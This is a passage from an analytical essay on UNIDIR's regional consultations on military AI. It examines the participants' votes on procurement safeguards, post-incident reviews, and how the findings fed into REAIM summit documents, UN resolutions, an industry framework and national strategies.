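| Africa | 135 | 45 | 0.7 points |
| Asia-Pacific | 95 | 32 | 1.1 points |
| West Asia and the Middle East | 66 | 22 | 1.5 points |
| Europe and North America | 30 | 10 | 3.3 points |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 24 | 8 | 4.2 points |

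These totals are inferred, and larger ones could also fit. But the other two systems give nearly the same totals, such as 24 and 27 votes for Latin America and the Caribbean, and 32 and 31 for Europe and North America. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the real totals were much larger. Not every total is a multiple of three, presumably because a few people left a vote unused.

The known attendance figures are consistent with the estimates. According to *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, about 40 officials from 12 countries attended the Seoul meeting, along with experts from industry and think tanks. *CS DEFENCE OPENS 2025 AFRICA REGIONAL REAIM CONSULTATIONS* (2025), from Kenya's Ministry of Defence, lists 17 African countries at the Nairobi meeting. Pakistan's state news agency, APP, also reported 17 states at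 the Islamabad meeting, in *Foreign Secretary emphasizes need for principle-guided AI development*.

Percentages from small groups are easy to misread. In Latin America and the Caribbean, seven of the eight voters probably chose reliability, although its 29.2% share looks like a modest lead. If one of them had switched a vote to pre-deployment information, that measure's share would have risen from zero to 4.2%. Afina writes that using vote shares gives every participant's vote equal weight. This is true within a region, but when regions are compared, one Latin American or Caribbean vote changes a share more than five times as much as one African vote.

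Afina cautions that the results only indicate priorities expressed at the meetings and do not represent regional positions. Another reason for caution is that selected people from companies, universities and civil society voted alongside state delegations, and the annex does not separate their votes. Participants also discussed the measures in groups before voting, so the eight or ten voters in a small region may have influenced one another.

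### What the regions preferred

Legal review of the decision-support system received between 16.1 and 18.5% of the votes in each of the five regions, and roughly half the voters in each region chose it. The regions agreed more closely on this than on any other popular measure. Participants explained that software advising on the use of force can directly affect civilians and how commanders apply humanitarian law. In West Asia and the Middle East, only about two of 22 voters had wanted regular legal reviews of the electronic warfare system.

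The other half may still have cared about the law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires states parties to review new weapons, whatever a contract says, so some voters may have saved their votes for things that only a supplier can provide, such as training data.

In comparing regions, Afina mainly contrasts West Asia and the Middle East with Europe and North America. Complete control of maintenance received 12.1–14.7% in West Asia and the Middle East and 3.1–3.3% in Europe and North America. Third-party review received 0–4.4% and 3.1–16.1%, respectively. Participants in Islamabad linked their preference to the large share of research that government agencies carry out in their region. They wanted the state to keep authority over the system and its data, and worried about outside interference with systems operating near sensitive borders. Afina suggests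 that the European and North American votes may reflect existing practice and the culture of public–private partnerships there.

The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The European and North American group cast a single vote for maintenance for each system, and the same person may have cast it each time. African participants also voted heavily for control of maintenance (14.7–17%) and rarely for third-party review (2.2–4.5%), so state-run research is unlikely to be the only reason. Dependence on foreign suppliers may be another. In the 2024 consultations, Afina found a general wish in Africa to move away from overdependence on Western technology.

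The contrast between African and Asia-Pacific voters, which Afina does not discuss, is better supported because these were the two largest groups. About 23 of 45 African voters wanted control of maintenance for the electronic warfare system, compared with about five of 32 in the Asia-Pacific. One or two changed votes would not have closed this gap. The gap was nearly as wide for decision support and narrower for the swarm.

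### Where the text and the figures disagree

Afina concludes that participants' priorities depended on what the system does. She judges that they cared most about upkeep for electronic warfare, about performance for the swarm, and about review and information for decision support. The figures for the swarm fit her conclusion best. Performance reviews, maintenance and reliability together received between 37.5 and 54.6% of the votes in every region, while any three measures would have received 30% if votes had been spread evenly.

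The electronic warfare figures fit Afina's description less well. She writes that maintenance, pre-deployment information and reliability account for "a substantial share of votes in every region". Together they received 53.3% of votes in Africa but only 23.3% in Europe and North America, where they would have received more if votes had been spread evenly across all the measures. Nobody in the Latin American and Caribbean group voted for pre-deployment information. If upkeep means maintenance and reliability, it was not especially important for this system either, since those two measures together received more votes for the swarm in four of the five regions.

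For decision support, Afina describes pre-deployment information and reliability as consistently popular, alongside legal review. But pre-deployment information received only 3.2% in Europe and North America, and reliability only 7.4% in two other regions. The European and North American column also adds up to 93.4% instead of 100%. Its percentages fit a total of 31 votes, of which only 29 appear, so two votes are probably missing. If both were for pre-deployment information, its share would triple.

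Afina also describes support for third-party review as low in every region, but in Europe and North America it received 13.3% for electronic warfare, the same as reliability. For decision support it received 16.1%, and only digital forensics received more. She describes that region elsewhere as open to such reviews.

Afina infers from the wide spread of votes that states see assurance as a "portfolio of complementary measures" rather than looking for one dominant safeguard. That may well be true, but the voting rules would have produced a spread anyway, because each participant had to name three measures and so no measure could receive more than a third of the vote.

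UNIDIR could easily fix most of these problems by publishing the vote counts separately for officials and other participants. Readers could then see which differences rest on dozens of people and which on one or two.

### Wanting control without the staff

UNIDIR deliberately included measures that are hard to combine. The clearest conflict concerned maintenance. Many participants wanted the supplier to hand over all maintenance, but most of them also said their states lacked the people and technical capacity to maintain cutting-edge systems. That work includes retraining the AI as conditions change, which takes data and computing power as well as engineers.

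A buyer that leaves maintenance to a foreign company depends on the goodwill of that company and its government during a war, while a buyer that takes over maintenance without enough skilled staff may see the system steadily get worse. Argüello (2026), in a policy brief for the NPSGlobal Foundation, argues that the urgent challenge for most states is to buy and operate military AI without becoming dependent on others and eroding their sovereignty. Participants at the round tables preferred in-house maintenance "where possible", which does not solve the problem for states that cannot yet do this.

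Control of maintenance also conflicts with measure 8, which keeps the supplier responsible for reliability, because a company can hardly guarantee a system that someone else repairs and retrains. Some participants still wanted both. The African figures for the swarm are consistent with 44 voters, of whom 20 chose maintenance and 30 chose reliability, so at least six must have chosen both.

A gradual handover might reconcile the two. The supplier would train the buyer's staff and remain liable for each task until they took it over. Nobody can train them in two months, so the contract would have to cover the years after delivery, and the buyer would have to pay for the extra years.

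Participants were similarly torn about outside scrutiny. Third-party reviewers could supply expertise that a state lacks and make its use of AI more legitimate to the public, but they would also see military secrets. Participants suggested vetting the reviewers, giving the job to another government agency or a parliamentary body, or finding technical ways to protect confidential material. A government agency or parliamentary body would be easier to trust with secrets, but many would lack the expertise of an outside reviewer.

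### The review after an incident

In the second part of the exercise, participants reviewed what happened after they used one of the systems. It worked as intended at first, but its use had unintended consequences, both as a side effect and after a malfunction. The Europe and North America meeting skipped this part for lack of time, so the United States and Canadian delegations, which attended that meeting, missed the discussion of what suppliers owe their customers after a failure.

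Participants at the other four meetings were particularly concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, especially when there is little time to decide. They wanted armed forces to train users before deployment and to record what influenced each decision. A later review would also have to establish the legal status of the people and objects involved, whether the operation was militarily necessary, and whether the rules of engagement were lawful.

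Interface design could reduce the risk of automation bias. Participants wanted a decision-support system to show the commander its estimate of harm to civilians on the same screen as its other advice. If it displays a "success rate", the user should know what counts as success and which data the estimate uses. A risk assessment should list its sources and the weight given to each. An officer who sees only a high success rate may approve a strike without realising that the figure leaves out civilian deaths.

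None of the ten measures in the first part covers user training or interface design, although a buyer could write both into a contract. According to Afina, one state already sets out clear user requirements at the start of procurement, which helps it find obstacles early.

After an incident, participants would immediately suspend the system and send in a forensic unit. The investigators would retrace the decisions and legal assessments, look for the source of the malfunction and check whether an enemy had interfered. Participants pointed out that ordinary weapons also fail; a missile can stray off course, for example. But an AI system's opacity makes it harder to find the cause of a failure and to decide whether anyone could have predicted it.

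Such an investigation is much easier if the buyer has arranged for digital forensics before the purchase. Yet this measure received only 3.7–7% of the African votes, and in every region it received 10% or less for at least one of the three systems. Participants voted before they dealt with the incident, so UNIDIR could have them vote again at the end to find out whether the experience changes their priorities.

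Participants would also check whether the contract made the supplier liable and who should pay compensation. They noted that buyers in the Global South may have no effective legal means of pursuing a foreign company unless the contract covers liability after the sale. A state with two months to buy a weapon during a conflict would struggle to insist on such terms, which is a good argument for agreeing on standard clauses in peacetime.

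If an incident involved other countries, participants wanted governments to inform their neighbours and allies, counter disinformation and, where there was a nuclear element, bring in the International Atomic Energy Agency. They did not settle who should lead a joint investigation. They also suggested reporting incidents internationally so that other states could learn from them. But a government may be reluctant to publish an account of a failure that killed civilians, especially if it would show an enemy how the system works.

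## How the findings reached summits, the UN and companies

South Korea and the Netherlands convened both rounds of consultations, hosted the first two REAIM summits and sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. Officials who attended the consultations could therefore use ideas from them in later documents without citing them, which makes the consultations' influence plausible but hard to prove. The best evidence is a citation or shared wording, since a later document on the same subject may draw more on an earlier summit or on views diplomats already held.

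### The Seoul and A Coruña documents

Afina writes that South Korea "crystallized" the views from the 2024 consultations in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of the Seoul summit. The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) includes all six subjects on which states had broadly agreed and acknowledges the "regional events" before the summit. But most of the overlap is too general to show that it came from the consultations. The Blueprint also builds on the Call to Action from the 2023 summit in The Hague, which came before either round.

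A reference to "regional instruments" alongside international law is more specific. The phrase suits African states well, because they had based much of their approach on the African Charter and wanted a regional instrument on military AI, though it would also suit the European Union.

The table follows some of the consultations' subjects through the Blueprint and REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, the 2026 document.

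| Subject | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights law and regional instruments | Mentions both | Mentions only human rights law |
| Non-state armed groups | Controls to keep AI from "irresponsible actors"; terrorist groups in connection with weapons of mass destruction | Terrorist groups as a threat to military data |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over decisions to use them | No mention |
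| New international rules | "International normative frameworks" as a subject for dialogue | No mention |
| Policing and organised crime | No mention | No mention |
| Help for states with less capacity | Cooperation to reduce the "knowledge gap" | Regional centres of excellence, lists of contacts, technology cooperation |
| Companies | An invitation to share case studies and join exchanges | An invitation to work on interface design; future hosts to develop guidance jointly with industry |

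Latin American and Caribbean states thus got little from either document on organised crime, their main security concern.

Afina and Persi Paoli wrote their UNIDIR brief on RAISE's six priority areas to support preparations for the Seoul summit. It came out in September 2024, the month of the summit, which was probably too late to change the summit's text much, but UNIDIR was also advising the host directly.

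*Pathways to Action* is more practical than the Blueprint, as participants in the 2025 round had wanted. It encourages each government to name a national focal point, for example a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". Some states had told the organisers that none of their ministries was clearly responsible for military AI. The document also covers digital forensics, post-incident reviews and interface design, all of which came up in UNIDIR's procurement exercise.

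These parallels suggest influence, but *Pathways to Action* mentions neither the consultations nor UNIDIR. Its clearest borrowing is from the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Netherlands set up. It cites the Commission and recommends a "responsible by design" approach, and *Responsible by Design* is the title of the Commission's report. UNIDIR also contributed experts to the Commission, which makes its own influence even harder to isolate. Afina's report on the 2025 round came out at the summit itself, but the drafters could have used advance copies or their own notes, since their governments had convened the meetings.

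### Why some states did not endorse

The Call to Action has 58 endorsements and the Blueprint 63, according to HCSS, the Dutch think tank that runs the Commission's secretariat. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the joint declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The United States, which had endorsed the Blueprint, did not sign, and neither did China.

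By July 2026, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 states. Only four are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three Latin American (Chile, Ecuador and Panama). Every government that hosted or co-hosted a consultation in either year is on the list, except Costa Rica. Hosting may have strengthened their commitment, but governments that already supported REAIM were more likely to offer to host.

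During the 2025 round, states explained why they had or had not endorsed the earlier documents. Several Latin American and Caribbean states objected to the Blueprint's paragraph on nuclear weapons, which calls for human control over decisions to use them, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal" of a world without nuclear weapons. The region has a nuclear-weapon-free zone and has long campaigned for abolition, and these states feared that any such language could make the weapons seem legitimate. By contrast, states elsewhere considered AI and nuclear weapons a "low hanging fruit" for REAIM, because governments could discuss the subject there informally.

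States also disagreed about risk. Many European and North American representatives liked how the documents treat both foreseen and unforeseen risks. Latin American and Caribbean states wanted more emphasis on preventing harm, and some gave this as a reason for not endorsing them. Other participants, from various regions, thought the documents neglected the gap between states that can develop AI and states that cannot. Some also worried that, because the commitments are voluntary, states would carry them out unevenly.

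Much of the reluctance was procedural. A few states joined online consultations on the draft Blueprint and appreciated them, but a few others first saw the text at the summit. Endorsement can require clearance from several ministries, so a late draft may prevent a government from endorsing even if it agrees with the whole text. Spain received ten endorsements after the summit, which is consistent with this problem. Sending drafts out earlier would help, but participants recognised that the host might then receive more comments than it could reconcile.

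States without a national policy on military AI also found it difficult to endorse an international one. Some were waiting for their governments to finish a strategy, and after staff turnover, new officials often had no record of their predecessors' discussions. Afina reports that many states that did not endorse the Blueprint kept coming to the consultations, so not endorsing it does not necessarily mean a lack of interest.

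These explanations concern the earlier documents and do not fully account for the drop in 2026. The drafters had removed the nuclear paragraph by then, but Brazil, Mexico and Costa Rica are still missing from Spain's list. It is unknown whether the paragraph was removed because of Latin American objections. Delegates also gave Reuters a reason for the low number of signatures that better drafting would not have addressed. According to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), tensions between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

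### From the summits to the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the first General Assembly resolution on military AI in autumn 2024. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Only North Korea and Russia voted against. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

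HCSS writes that the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) draws on the first two summit documents, and the wording supports this. Both the Blueprint and the resolution list the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, and both refer to humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives. States stress the "responsible application" of AI in the resolution, although some governments later told the UN that they oppose the concept of "responsible" military AI.

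The resolution adds the spread of AI to non-state actors to the list of risks. Participants had raised this risk at every consultation in 2024, but it is a standard worry in arms control, so its addition is weak evidence that the consultations influenced the resolution. Overall, there is good evidence that the summits influenced the UN, but the evidence that the consultations did is mostly indirect.

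In the resolution, the Assembly also asked for the views of states and others by 11 April 2025. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) mention that UNIDIR wrote a briefing note to help states prepare their replies. UNIDIR also held its first global conference two weeks before the deadline. Some governments may therefore have drawn on UNIDIR's work in their replies to the Secretary-General, so his 2025 report, which summarises their views, is a slightly less independent check on Afina's account of the consultations.

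UNIDIR's own submission is the best-documented case of the consultations' influence. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications*, cite Afina's report on the 2024 round for the finding that regions define the "military domain" differently. They then propose four categories of operation:

- armed conflict, whether or not it is between states;
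- other operations that require force, such as counter-piracy and counter-terrorism;
- support to national security, such as border security and action against organised crime;
- military assistance, such as disaster relief and peace operations.

The categories include Latin American concerns, which neither summit document does. But they cannot determine which law applies, because violence in a counter-insurgency operation, for example, can become intense enough to count as an armed conflict. The submission acknowledges this overlap and presents the categories as illustrative.

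The paper ends with a ten-step road map, with one step for the UN, two for regions and seven for national governments. At the UN, Persi Paoli and colleagues propose a regular process in which states would first agree on core principles and later develop voluntary norms, perhaps as a code of conduct. They say these norms could become a foundation for future multilateral instruments. Starting with voluntary measures postpones the dispute over a treaty, but opponents of a treaty fear that the norms will become such a foundation.

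### The UN's follow-up in 2025 and 2026

A year later, South Korea and the Netherlands brought a second resolution to the First Committee, which adopted it on 6 November 2025, as Lee reports in *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee*. The full Assembly then passed it as resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The United States joined Russia in opposing it.

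The resolution provides for a three-day meeting of states in 2026 to exchange views and consider next steps, with a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The meeting took place in Geneva in June. It was a step towards the regular process described in UNIDIR's submission, though a single meeting falls far short of that. States had also asked for further UN discussion themselves, so the submission may not have led to the meeting.

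In autumn 2026, the First Committee continued its separate work on autonomous weapons. In *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed broad support for a resolution there. But the LAWS talks in November left open whether any future measures would bind states.

### REAIM's place outside the UN

Many states in the 2025 round wanted governments to hold formal talks at the UN. They argued that every state can take part there and knows the rules of procedure, whereas a REAIM host decides whom to invite and how to draft the text. Small foreign ministries also have few experts and must choose where to send them. Some states worried about ending up with commitments shaped in a forum where they had little say. Several did not understand how REAIM was supposed to relate to the First Committee or the LAWS talks, and asked for a long-term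 strategy.

Supporters replied that REAIM lets officials do things that are harder in the UN, such as talking to companies without negotiating every sentence, seeing new technology demonstrated and learning how others put principles into practice. Some participants proposed that REAIM become an "implementation accelerator and multi-stakeholder bridge", leaving room for the First Committee to handle talks between states.

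This division of labour is sensible, and *Pathways to Action* partly reflects it by describing REAIM as a place to develop ideas that complement other initiatives. But the paper sets no long-term strategy. It also leaves it to "upcoming" hosts to work with industry, although participants had asked for a permanent point of contact. According to UNIDIR, its director, Robin Geiss, said at the summit that REAIM was at an "inflection point" and that the growth of UN processes called for coherence.

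UNIDIR's own proposals add to the uncertainty. In its 2025 submission, UNIDIR proposed a UN process that would promote engagement with companies and civil society, develop confidence-building measures and help states build capacity. If the process did all this well, REAIM would have few advantages besides speed and informality.

The UN process was more inclusive, with 167 states voting for the second resolution and 45 endorsing *Pathways to Action* at A Coruña. But the resolution mostly arranges further discussion, while *Pathways to Action* contains detailed recommendations on testing, training and legal review, so these counts don't measure how much states agreed to. Moving the talks to the UN would not win US support, since the United States also opposed the resolution.

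### A framework for companies

The most visible development after the 2025 consultations was the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain, a new project that UNIDIR and the UN human rights office (OHCHR) launched at A Coruña. According to UNIDIR, it will consist of voluntary principles and practical guidelines for companies. Governments could also use it to decide what to expect from suppliers.

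In February 2026, UNIDIR launched the drafting of the framework, which it still called "proposed". The drafters intend to start from international law and draw on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, OHCHR's work with technology companies, REAIM and RAISE. Companies, governments, regional organisations, researchers and civil society can contribute. The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, while others have chosen to remain anonymous. Before the launch, companies at the summit discussed gaps in current assurance methods and ways that buyers might misuse AI, in a closed meeting where nobody could be quoted by name.

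The project closely matches what participants requested in the 2025 round. They wanted companies and states to write guiding principles together, and buyers in the Global South wanted a baseline for suppliers. But UNIDIR facilitated those discussions, wrote the report that recommended "structured engagement with industry" and then launched the project. It had also been working with Microsoft on RAISE since 2024. The consultations probably strengthened the case for the framework and influenced its contents, but UNIDIR might well have pursued something similar without them.

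Companies can help draft the guidelines without committing to anything. UNIDIR hopes this will encourage more of them to take part, but it also means a list of contributors is not evidence that the guidelines are being used. Better evidence would be a company changing its sales policy, or a defence ministry putting the guidelines into a contract. In October 2026, UNIDIR's *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026) still argued that states need a shared framework.

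SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) discusses the danger that companies will steer international policy on military AI towards their own interests, and how states can reduce this danger while still working with companies. An industry framework is especially vulnerable to this because its drafters need companies' technical knowledge and later their cooperation.

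Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* starts from the same UN Guiding Principles but reaches much stricter conclusions. The campaign group wants companies to stop developing or selling autonomous weapons that work without meaningful human control. It also wants states to suspend AI in the use of force, including in decision-support systems, until international rules and effective safeguards exist. A voluntary framework written with suppliers is unlikely to go that far. Its value will depend on whether it asks companies to give up any sales, such as those to buyers who refuse to say how they will use a system.

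### Guidelines for national strategies

UNIDIR's other practical project helps governments write national strategies on AI in security and defence. The *Draft guidelines for the development of a national strategy on AI* explains that most national AI policies barely mention defence, and cites the UN Secretary-General's earlier recommendation that states urgently develop such strategies. The project was therefore justified independently of the consultations.

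UNIDIR presented the draft at UN headquarters on 25 October 2024. Its *Guidelines for the development of national strategies on AI* (2024) lists speakers from Kenya, France and Singapore, which have each co-hosted a consultation. Participants in the 2025 round recommended that future REAIM work acknowledge the guidelines and help states develop a framework for assessing risk. *Pathways to Action* calls for risk assessments but does not mention the guidelines.

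The final version, UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, came out on 19 October 2026 and covers technical, legal and political considerations. It is too early to judge its effect on national policy. But the draft had been available for two years, so UNIDIR could ask the governments that used it what they changed as a result.

Since June 2026, UNIDIR has also had a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which brings together RAISE, the yearly conference, the industry framework and an online portal of national AI policies. The centre is permanent and does not depend on the next REAIM summit, though UNIDIR still relies on voluntary funding. It does not include the regional consultations, so a third round would still need governments to convene it.

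### Did the consultations prompt African strategies?

At the 2025 meeting in Nairobi, participants observed that many of Africa's AI strategies, and efforts to write them, had emerged between 2024 and 2025. They credited the 2024 consultations, which they said had raised awareness and encouraged governments to act. The body of Afina's report attributes this view to the participants, but the executive summary states as UNIDIR's own view that progress across regions attests to "the catalytic effect of sustained regional dialogue".

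The timing fits another explanation equally well. African ministers endorsed the African Union's Continental AI Strategy in June 2024, the same month as the first Nairobi consultation. That strategy encourages member states to develop national policies, mainly for economic and social development. A government that began work on its own strategy later that year could have been responding to the African Union, the consultation, both, or the general excitement about AI.

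The participants' account deserves some weight, since officials know what happened in their ministries. But they gave it at a meeting convened by REAIM's organisers, where crediting the initiative would have been natural. Afina does not name the governments or quote their strategies, so nobody else can check the link. National policies could also have influenced support for REAIM, because states told UNIDIR that having one made it easier to endorse REAIM's documents.

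The contents of the strategies would be more informative than their dates. A defence chapter that uses ideas from the consultations would be much stronger evidence of the consultations' influence than a general AI strategy that hardly mentions the armed forces. Researchers could also compare African states that attended in 2024 with similar states that did not.

Participants from several regions said that the Call to Action and the Blueprint had informed their internal discussions, national guidelines and legal reviews of new weapons. This is plausible because a foreign ministry deciding whether to endorse a text must consult the defence ministry and the lawyers, which can start a discussion even if the government never signs.
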